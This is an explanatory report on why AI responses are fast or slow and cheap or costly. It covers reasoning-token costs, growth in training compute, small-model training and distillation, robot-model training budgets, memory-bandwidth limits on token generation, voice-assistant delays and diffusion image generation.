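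An answer can cost more and take longer even when the price per token falls. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million output tokens, writes 50 tokens a second and answers a question in 500 tokens. The answer costs half a cent and takes 10 seconds. A new model costs $2 per million and writes 100 tokens a second, but it generates 9,500 reasoning tokens before its 500-token answer. Its tokens are 80% cheaper and arrive twice as fast, yet the answer costs 2 cents and takes 100 seconds. If the new model could answer as well as the old one without the reasoning, the answer would take only 5 seconds and cost a tenth of a cent. A voice assistant might skip the reasoning, while a programmer with a difficult bug would probably wait for it.

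### Cheaper answers and faster answers

Falling prices are weak evidence of falling delays, because the cheapest provider is often not the fastest. Providers can trade speed for lower prices, for example by batching requests. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price for each model, partly so that changes in this trade-off would not distort the trend, so their series tracks the price for users who are willing to wait. Epoch AI used the developer's own price or the median across providers, but it did not hold speed fixed either.

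Companies also charge extra for speed. OpenAI offers a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, according to CodeReport Global. In the example above, such a mode would cut the wait from 100 seconds to 40 and raise the bill from 2 cents to 4. The user would still wait four times as long as with the old model.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports a price index that fell 71% a year when comparing models with the same ability and output speed. This is the best evidence that speed has become cheaper too, since buyers were not just getting lower prices in exchange for slower service. But output speed is only the rate at which a model writes once it has started. The index does not hold fixed the time before the first word or the number of tokens a model needs, and either could make a voice assistant miss its deadline.

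Only some of the savings also shorten the wait for a response. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in prices into two parts: models that use fewer parameters for each token, and techniques that make each parameter cheaper to run. Using fewer parameters reduces the arithmetic and the data that the chip has to fetch from memory, so the same chip can usually produce each token sooner. The second part includes methods that help a provider serve more people at once, which may not speed up the response for any one of them. Among the more capable models, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little, which suggests that using fewer parameters per token accounted for much of the fall in price and that some of the savings also made responses faster.

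In the same analysis, the price of input tokens had fallen almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. This is less encouraging for real-time use. A model can read many input tokens at once, but most language models write their output one token at a time, so output accounts for most of the wait for a long answer.

All these price trends are for text and code. Zhu's data leave out images, audio and video, and Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games. The trends are an even weaker guide to the price of robot control. A robot that runs its model on its own computer can benefit from a smaller model, but it gains nothing when a cloud provider fits more customers onto each chip.

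## How larger training budgets produce faster models

A model with fewer parameters usually runs faster but tends to be less capable. Developers can make up much of the difference by spending more on training, either to give the small model far more data than usual or to train it to copy a larger one. Language-model developers have had the money to do both, while robot models have had much smaller training budgets.

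### Why training budgets have grown so fast

The compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval, fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 1,600 times as much and the most of any training run that Epoch AI knows of. Companies rarely publish these figures now, so newer models may well have used more.

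Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this growth. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did the year before. Together, these rates produce the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute. If budgets had stayed flat, five years of cheaper chips would have raised training compute about 7-fold instead of about 3,000-fold.

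Developers spend this much because the gains from extra compute are predictable but shrink as models improve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers can estimate how much better a model will be before they commit to an expensive run. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues fitted a formula to results from Google DeepMind. By that formula, halving the part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove takes about 49 times the compute. A developer with a fixed budget would wait almost ten years for chips to get that much cheaper, whereas one whose training compute grows fivefold a year would reach that level in about two and a half years.

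Investors and customers have supplied the money. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These totals include the cost of serving customers. Even within research and development (R&D), a model's final training run takes up less than half of compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At OpenAI in 2024, most R&D compute went to experiments.

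Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, which have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could add more chips, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can outpace that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share is large, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production.

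### How many operations a model needs

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token with the finished model takes about 2N. The chip performs two operations per parameter for each token: it multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Training also requires a backward pass through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, which brings the total to about 6 per parameter per token.

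GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to Epoch AI's figure. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which becomes significant in long documents. For mixture-of-experts models, N should count only the parameters that each token uses.

Under the 2N rule, making a model larger to improve it also makes it slower. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google ran into this problem with its robot models. RT-1 had 35 million parameters. Its successor RT-2, released in 2023, had billions and could do much more. For example, it moved a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift when researchers asked it to, although she did not appear in the robot training data. But RT-2 was too large for the robot's own computer, so Google ran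 it in a data centre and sent each command over the network.

### Training a small model on more data

Because 6ND depends only on the product of N and D, a developer can spend the same budget on a large model with less data or a small model with more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that a fixed training budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The same budget would train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 12 trillion tokens, or about 1,500 tokens per parameter.

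Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted an equation for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the uncertainty that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third as it sees more data. Besiroglu and colleagues later reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the equation fitted them poorly. Their own version is:

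L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 12.25 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Operations per generated token | 140 billion | 16 billion |
| Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | 1.937 | 1.953 |
| Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | 1.974 | 2.024 |

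The small model needs about a ninth as many operations per token as the large one, and the chip has about a ninth as much data to fetch. At 16 bits per parameter, a B100 could read the small model from memory in 2 ms and the large one in 17.5 ms.

The small model's loss is slightly higher. Under the original fit, its uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among about 7.1 equally likely options, compared with 6.9 for the large model. Under the newer fit, the numbers are 7.6 and 7.2.

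The fits differ more on whether the small model could ever match the large one. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation predicts that it would after about 26 trillion tokens, which would take a little over twice the original training budget. Besiroglu and colleagues' equation predicts that it never would, because the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters can't fall below 1.99 however much data it sees. The newer fit is probably more reliable, because it gives a best size for the original budget of about 73 billion parameters, close to the size Hoffmann and colleagues chose, while their own equation gives about 32 billion.

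The experiments behind both equations used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so a run of 12 trillion tokens is far outside their range. Loss is also an average over ordinary text, so a small difference in loss can hide a large difference on a particular task.

Even so, training a small model this way can save compute overall. The small model uses 124 billion fewer operations for each token it generates, so after about 4.7 trillion tokens it has saved as much compute as its whole training run used. A popular chatbot could generate that many tokens quickly. Meta went somewhat further than this example in 2024, when it trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

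Developers can't keep using larger budgets to train small models on more data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with as much compute as Grok 4 used would take about 10,000 trillion tokens, which is probably more text than the whole web contains. A developer would have to repeat data, generate new data with another model, or spend the money on a larger model.

### Distilling a large model into a small one

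A large model can also help train a small one. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text. In distillation, the small model, called the student, also learns from the probability that a large model, the teacher, gave to every possible next token. After "She poured the tea into a", the text might continue with "cup". The teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 5%, so the student also learns that "mug" would have been a reasonable answer. Developers can also have the teacher write whole answers and train the student on those, which works even without access to the teacher's probabilities.

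With distillation, a company can spend most of its budget on a large teacher model that is too slow for its customers, then release a student model that responds faster. Developers of image models use a related method to cut the number of denoising steps.

The teacher adds to the computation needed for each training token. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model above teaches the 8-billion-parameter one. For every token, the teacher uses 140 billion operations to produce its probabilities, and the student uses 48 billion to learn from them. The budget that covered 12 trillion tokens of ordinary training would now cover only about 3 trillion, not counting the teacher's own training. A developer can reduce the computation per student by storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them for several students.

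*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if the teacher model already exists or will teach many students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training works better. Large companies usually have a suitable teacher because they are building large models anyway.

### How soon small models catch up

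In late 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The comparison used several measures, including GPQA, a science exam, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. An RTX 4090, one such card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 12 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 48 billion at 4 bits. The gap has sometimes been shorter, as when the 14-billion-parameter Phi 4 matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond after seven months.

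Larger training budgets are only part of the reason. Epoch AI also estimates that better methods and data make a model of a given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year. A small model released a year later benefits even if its developer spends no more, and these comparisons don't separate that benefit from the effect of larger budgets.

A small model that matches an older large one's benchmark score may still know less about obscure subjects, because it has fewer parameters to store facts in. A developer can also raise the score by choosing training data that resembles a popular test.

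### Training budgets of robot models

The largest models for robotic manipulation, which covers tasks such as folding laundry, typically used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields, according to Epoch AI data through mid-2025. Several well-known robot models used even less.

| Robot model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest frontier model's compute at the time |
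|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 2.7% (GPT-4) |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.2% (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| π0 | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.1% (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.2% (Grok 3) |

*Compute figures from Epoch AI.*

Even these figures can overstate how much compute went into learning to move. Many robot models start from a model already trained on text and images, and the totals can include that earlier training. Epoch AI lists 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM-SayCan, a robot system from 2022, and the same number for PaLM, the language model it uses.

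Robot models cost little to train compared with language models. If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, π0's training compute would cost about $120,000, and that of Chinchilla, a language model, about $1.1 million. Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't seem to be holding these robots back.

Robot data are harder to get because collecting them requires robots, operators, and someone to reset the scene between attempts, none of which counts as training compute (*Physical AI*, 2026). Robot recordings also resemble one another so closely that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a formula in which each repetition of the data is worth less than the one before closely predicted a robot model's loss.

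Several companies now get around the shortage by recording people instead of robots. One of them, Generalist, reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week. It argued that robotics was no longer limited by data. That may be true for Generalist, but other companies would struggle to collect as much data. An executive at another robotics company, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, estimated that it would take about 1,000 people more than half a year.

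With this much data, Generalist could test how a robot model's size affects what it learns. It trained versions of its model GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next movement in a task it had never seen. The 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, while the larger ones kept getting better. This limits how far developers can speed up a robot model by training a very small one for longer. By the 2N rule, the 7-billion-parameter model needs seven times as many operations per token as the 1-billion-parameter one. However, Generalist published compute only relative to its 7-billion-parameter model, so outsiders can't work out how many FLOP the smallest model had used when it stopped improving.

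For the larger models, Generalist found that error after training on a specific task followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the general training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. Every doubling of D cuts the error by the same percentage, so the company can estimate how much data it needs to reach a given error. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) measured scaling laws across many published robotics papers before GEN-0, although Generalist later wrote that GEN-0 had shown for the first time that such laws exist in robotics.

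Other developers have found that larger models and more data improve results. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of data, and the larger ones predicted movements more accurately. The 5-billion-parameter model began to overfit, or memorise its examples instead of learning from them, when it was trained on only 2,500 or 5,000 hours. *RoboJEPA* (2026) is more useful for comparing budgets because it counted every training operation. Its models, which predict how a scene will change, had 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and no single size was best at every budget.

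More data has also made robots better at completing tasks, which lower prediction error alone doesn't guarantee. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found that success rates rose steadily as its robot data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. For GR00T N1.7, Nvidia found that increasing human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. Its successor, GR00T 2, used about 403,000 hours of human video. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, 易 (2026) reported that average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of video grew in a controlled comparison.

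Larger training budgets seem to make robots more reliable and quicker to teach. Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, used more compute than GEN-0 and over half a million hours of data. After about an hour of robot data for each task, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without the general training. Generalist also changed its training methods and the software that runs the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to compute and data alone.

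GEN-1.5 followed in August after more than eight months of continuous training, close to Epoch AI's nine-month limit. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, it succeeded at short tasks 59% of the time after seeing each one once, averaged over ten tasks. With five minutes of examples and ten small updates to its parameters, the average rose to 83%. Generalist has not published the model's size or its training compute. GEN-0's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or all 270,000 hours in four and a half days. At that pace, eight months would cover GEN-1's half a million hours about 29 times. GEN-1.5 therefore probably had a much larger dataset, repeated its data many times, or was slower to train.

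A larger model can also make up for scarce robot data. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built robot models on top of vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. After 10 demonstrations, the largest succeeded 87.8% of the time, slightly more often than the smallest did after 50. The largest took 216 ms to compute each set of movements, which is fast enough for handling a bowl on a table but slow for one on a moving belt. Distilling it into a smaller model might shorten that delay, but could also lose some of the benefit of its size.

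## What sets the delay of a single response

When a language model writes an answer for one person, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, so faster arithmetic barely shortens the wait. Developers speed up responses mainly by fetching fewer bytes for each token or by generating several tokens per fetch. In spoken conversation, a good deal of the delay comes from the network and from waiting to be sure that the speaker has finished.

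### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the shortest time in which a chip could finish a computation:

time = max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes / memory bandwidth)

The formula uses the larger of the two times because a chip can fetch the next numbers while it multiplies the previous ones. Without overlap, the total time would be the sum of the two, which is at most twice the larger, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

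Whether arithmetic or fetching data takes longer depends on the computation's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches. A chip's balance point is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte. A computation with an intensity below the balance point leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. Jiang and colleagues give a balance point of 219 for Nvidia's B100 and 1,481 for Jetson Thor, whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic speed.

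Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tokens by large grids of parameters. Suppose a chip multiplies B tokens by a grid with D rows and F columns, stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. It does 2BDF operations and fetches about 2DF bytes, provided B is much smaller than D and F:

arithmetic intensity ≈ 2BDF / 2DF = B

An H100 therefore has to process about 295 tokens at once before arithmetic sets the pace.

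### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model can read a whole prompt in one pass because all its tokens are already there. A prompt of more than a few hundred tokens usually keeps the arithmetic units busy, although *SPAD* (2025) found that memory bandwidth matters more for very short ones, such as 64 tokens. The model then writes its answer one token per pass, because each token depends on the ones before it. Arithmetic intensity drops to one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). That is less than 1% of the H100's balance point.

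A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it from memory to generate each token. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs 2.4 ms per token and can generate at most about 420 tokens a second. Jetson Thor reads 270 gigabytes a second, so it needs 30 ms per token and can generate at most 34 a second. The arithmetic for one token would take the H100 only about 0.016 ms, so a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate tokens no faster. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes the H100 about 16 ms of arithmetic and the same 2.4 ms of memory reads, so it could process the whole prompt in about the time it needs to generate seven tokens.

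A model writes more slowly as a conversation gets longer. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache, and the chip has to fetch this cache, along with the model's weights, for each new token. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the cache for 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 gigabytes, about a quarter as much as the model itself at 16 bits. Later models have much smaller caches.

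Actual speeds fall short of these ceilings, especially on fast chips. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a 16-bit model with about 7 billion parameters. An L4, a modest data-centre card with 300 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, took 62 ms per token and reached 81% of its ceiling. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but generated tokens only about four times as fast, reaching 27% of its ceiling.

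Some of the lost time goes to starting the hundreds of small programs, called kernels, that run for each token. Starting them takes about as long on a fast chip as on a slow one. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of kernels and replayed it with a single command, the H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to this overhead. But the replayed version still took 11.8 ms per token, about three times as long as the fetching alone should take, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

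SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) offers part of an explanation. Each kernel still has to set up and clear away its work, and the delay before memory begins to deliver data has not improved between chip generations, although bandwidth has. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software that turns a whole model into one continuously running program. On eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, it generated 494 tokens a second with the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 at 8 bits, compared with 136 for the best conventional software at that precision. If bandwidth were the only limit, the speed would be about 1,500 tokens a second. However, TileRT can serve only one user at a time, and engineers have to adapt it to each new model.

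Splitting a model across several chips adds their bandwidths together, but the chips have to exchange results. On a machine with eight H100s, one exchange takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*. In a model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer, these minimum delays would add 4.8 ms per token. Allowing for them, Epoch AI estimates that writing speed grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the model's size. Doubling the speed thus takes either eight times the bandwidth or a model a quarter of the size. At the 23% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, bandwidth takes about ten years to grow eightfold.

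### Batching trades speed for price

Once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter for several users' tokens in little extra time. The table shows theoretical limits for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with an 8,192-token conversation for each user and a compact cache, from *All About Transformer Inference* in *How To Scale Your Model*.

| Users served together | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
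|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 179 | 1,429 |
| 16 | 7.2 ms | 138 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 17.0 ms | 59 | 3,757 |

Serving 64 users at once cuts the hardware cost per token to about a sixteenth of the cost with one user, but each user waits four times as long for a token. Adding users saves less as the batch grows because they share the parameters but not the caches, and eventually the arithmetic also limits speed.

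The trade-off can be steeper in practice. In one configuration SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $3.60 an hour, a million tokens cost 17 cents at the slow setting and $5 at the fast one. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), the "fast modes" that AI companies sell at a premium run on the same chips as the ordinary service, but with smaller batches.

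Some speeds are unavailable on standard hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares the cost of serving each user 200 tokens a second on different systems. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $5.92 on its GB200 system. In long agent sessions, none of the four systems tested with that model could reach 200 tokens a second.

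Chip makers tend to quote both throughput per chip and speed per user, which trade off against each other. In 2025 Nvidia advertised 60,000 tokens a second per chip and 1,000 per user for the open model gpt-oss, presumably at different batch sizes. It also reported that better software had cut the cost of a million tokens fivefold in two months on the same B200 chips, to two cents.

### Getting more from each fetch

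Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to fetch. Going from 16 bits to 4 should let a model write up to four times as fast for a single user, and it frees memory for other users' caches. The gain depends heavily on software. On the L4, Chen's model should have gone from 62.3 ms per token to about 16 ms, but three 4-bit programs took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 ms. The slowest converts the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying, which uses up nearly all the time saved. With the fastest program, the cheap L4 came fairly close to the 11.8 ms of an H100 running the 16-bit model.

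Quantization lowers costs most when batches are small. It gives very large batches almost no benefit if the chip still multiplies at 16 bits, because arithmetic already limits the speed. Cutting too many bits can also make the answers worse.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the data fetched from memory by using only part of the network for each token. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5 would take up about 370 gigabytes, but a chip would fetch only about 21 gigabytes for each token it writes. A single user therefore gets roughly the speed of a model one eighteenth the size. The operator still has to keep all 370 gigabytes in memory, which usually means paying for several chips. Batching also saves less in small batches, because different users' tokens need different parts of the network and the chip has to fetch more of it. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that such designs have made bandwidth the bottleneck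 even in some prompt reading.

Speculative decoding puts the idle arithmetic units to work. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass, which takes about as long as writing one token because the chip fetches the same parameters either way. The system keeps the guesses up to the first mistake, plus one token from the large model itself. With k guesses that are each right with probability p, independently of one another, a pass yields on average

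(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p) tokens.

If the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each guess is right 80% of the time, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average. If a pass takes 20 ms and each guess takes 1 ms, the average time per token falls from 20 ms to about 7 ms.

Real gains are usually smaller. Epoch AI found that speculative decoding can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost and with no loss of quality. But larger batches use up the idle arithmetic capacity. *PAPI* (2025) calculated that, for a 30-billion-parameter model serving 32 users on an Nvidia A100, arithmetic became the bottleneck in most of the network once the system checked more than six tokens at a time. Beyond that point, every wrong guess takes up computing time that could have served another user.

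### Chips that keep the model close at hand

To raise memory bandwidth, several companies have built chips with large amounts of memory next to the arithmetic units. The Cerebras CS-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and can fetch 21 million gigabytes a second, more than 6,000 times as much as an H100. It could read the 8-gigabyte model above in less than a microsecond, so other delays would limit its speed.

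Nvidia now also sells a system of this kind, the Groq 3 LPX. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on it, running Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. A single H100 could generate at most 108 tokens a second with that model at 8 bits, before counting the cache. The Groq system spreads the model over many chips, so this isn't a chip-to-chip comparison.

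On-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte than ordinary memory, so holding a large model in it requires a lot of expensive hardware. SemiAnalysis adds that an operator can switch GPUs between fast service and cheap service as demand changes, while a company that buys too many specialised chips is stuck with them. SemiAnalysis expects many operators to prefer software such as TileRT on the GPUs they already own, although it says no eight-GPU machine can match Cerebras's speed on a conventional 70-billion-parameter model.

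### How long a voice assistant takes to reply

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second. Even Jetson Thor could generate tokens that fast once it had started, so users of a voice assistant mainly notice the delay before the first sound.

Many voice assistants are cascades, in which one model turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. The system first has to detect that the user has finished. Current systems pass partial results from one stage to the next, because the delays would add up if each stage waited for the previous one to finish. *TASTE2* (2026), for example, describes a system that starts to synthesise speech after five tokens of the reply. In *X-Talk* (2025), another cascade, most of the delay came from writing and voicing the first sentence. Faster chips shorten the writing step. With the 8-gigabyte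 model, a 15-token sentence would take at least 440 ms on Jetson Thor and 36 ms on an H100.

They help less with deciding whether the user has finished speaking. *Voice-Light* (2026) measured a median of 758 ms between the end of speech and the first audio leaving the server, over 36 replies. In the 13 replies with detailed timings, the system took a median of 502 ms to decide that the user had finished. The language model then took 336 ms to produce its first word and the synthesiser another 444 ms, but the steps overlapped because the system began drafting replies before making that decision. The median delay was 667 ms when it could use such a draft and 1,513 ms in the four cases where it couldn't.

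A single model that takes in sound and produces sound can skip transcription. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter speech model produced its first token within about 40 ms in 90% of cases, compared with about 800 ms for a speech recogniser followed by a language model of similar size on the same H100. The difference nearly disappears in complete systems. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports 702 ms to the first audio for a single model and 755 ms for a cascade of separate models.

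The newest speech models are full-duplex, which means they listen and talk at the same time and need no separate component to detect when the speaker has finished. OpenAI released one, GPT-Live, in July 2026. Another, from Thinking Machines Lab, processes sound in 200 ms slices and replied after 0.40 seconds in the company's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*.

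Published delays often leave out much of the time a listener waits. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to GPT-Live and two cascades, and timed the replies from the listener's side. GPT-Live began to answer after 800 ms according to its own timestamps, as OpenAI advertises. But the listener waited a median of 2,445 ms, mostly because the audio took about 1,367 ms to travel through OpenAI's service and back. The Pipecat cascade took 2,616 ms, but the difference between the two systems is not statistically significant.

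| System | Median or average delay | What the test timed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' speech model | 0.40 s | reply in a benchmark run by its developer | The Decoder |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.18 s | reply in the same benchmark | The Decoder |
| Voice-Light cascade | 0.76 s | first audio leaving the server | *Voice-Light* |
| ChatGPT Voice app, March 2026 | 1.37 s | first audio | *TASTE2* |
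| GPT-Live | 2.44 s | first real answer at the listener's end | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Pipecat cascade | 2.62 s | first real answer at the listener's end | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| LiveKit cascade | 3.09 s | first real answer at the listener's end | Popoca Moran and colleagues |

The bottom three figures are higher partly because the researchers ignored fillers such as "one second" and used each product's default settings. By default, LiveKit waits for 0.55 seconds of silence and Pipecat for 0.2 seconds, which may explain much of the difference between them. All the tests ran from one computer on Wi-Fi, and another connection could give quite different delays. Uberti and Malkani (2026) report in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI in six months* that OpenAI made GPT-Live more responsive by running it closer to its users.

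GPT-Live had a clearer advantage in understanding the caller. It got 2.9% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with about 13% for the cascades. When the caller murmured "ok" while the agent was talking, the cascades treated it as acceptance of the price and registered a deal in 5 of 30 calls, while GPT-Live never did.

GPT-Live costs $0.05 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. That is $3 an hour, about the price of renting a whole H100. Uberti and Malkani found that they had to plan capacity by how many conversations the system could sustain while delivering all audio on time, rather than by how many requests a chip could handle. Batching can still spread the chip's cost across callers, but only while the audio stays on time.

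### Reasoning before answering

The listener hears nothing useful while a model writes its reasoning tokens. In half a second, the 8-gigabyte model could write at most 17 tokens on Jetson Thor and 210 on an H100. Even the Groq system, at 3,431 tokens a second, would write only about 1,700 in that time, and models often use several thousand on a hard problem.

Faster token generation doesn't shorten the wait if developers use the speed for longer reasoning, which can improve answers considerably. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds at the high setting, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Moving from minimal to high raises its score on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, from 71.8% to 96.6%.

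GPT-Live avoids some of this wait by having its voice model keep the conversation going while a larger model, such as GPT-5.5, reasons or searches the web in the background. OpenAI starts the larger model at the beginning of the call and has it read the opening context before anyone asks it a question. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can't fill the wait for a slow answer indefinitely. In the freight negotiations, checking a price or looking something up added about a second to the reply in all three systems, more than the difference between any two of them.

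## How image generation became interactive

In 2024 Midjourney v6, then a leading image generator, took 85 seconds per image on average, more than four times as long as DALL·E 3 HD, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. Some comparable services now take about 3 seconds and small models take less than one, though the highest-rated models still take much longer. Running the network 4 times per image instead of 100 contributed far more to the speedup than faster chips did.

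### From noise to image

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several passes through a network. In training, developers mix noise into real images and the network learns to undo the damage. Many current models use a version called flow matching. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) describes it as a straight line between an image x₀ and noise ε:

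x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The direction along the line is always ε − x₀, and the network learns to predict it from the noisy image and the prompt. To make a new image, the system fills the canvas with noise, asks the network for the direction v, moves a distance h back along it, and repeats:

x_(t−h) = x_t − h v

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along the line, its value is 0.2. The direction from image to noise is −1.2, so moving back by 0.5 times that amount adds 0.6 and brings the value to 0.8.

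One step would be enough if the network could predict the final image from pure noise, but at that point many images are still possible. If half the cats in the training images face left and half face right, the network's best prediction is an average of the two, and a single long step would produce a blur. After a short step, the partly formed image is slightly closer to one of them, so the next prediction is sharper. *IB-Flow* (2026) reports that flow matching follows straighter paths than older diffusion methods, but that both still need dozens to hundreds of passes through the network.

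Each of these moves is a denoising step. It takes one pass through the network, or two if the model uses guidance, which compares a prediction made with the prompt to one made without it and exaggerates the difference. The total time is roughly

time = passes × time per pass + encoding and decoding

Encoding turns the prompt into numbers, and decoding turns the network's output into pixels.

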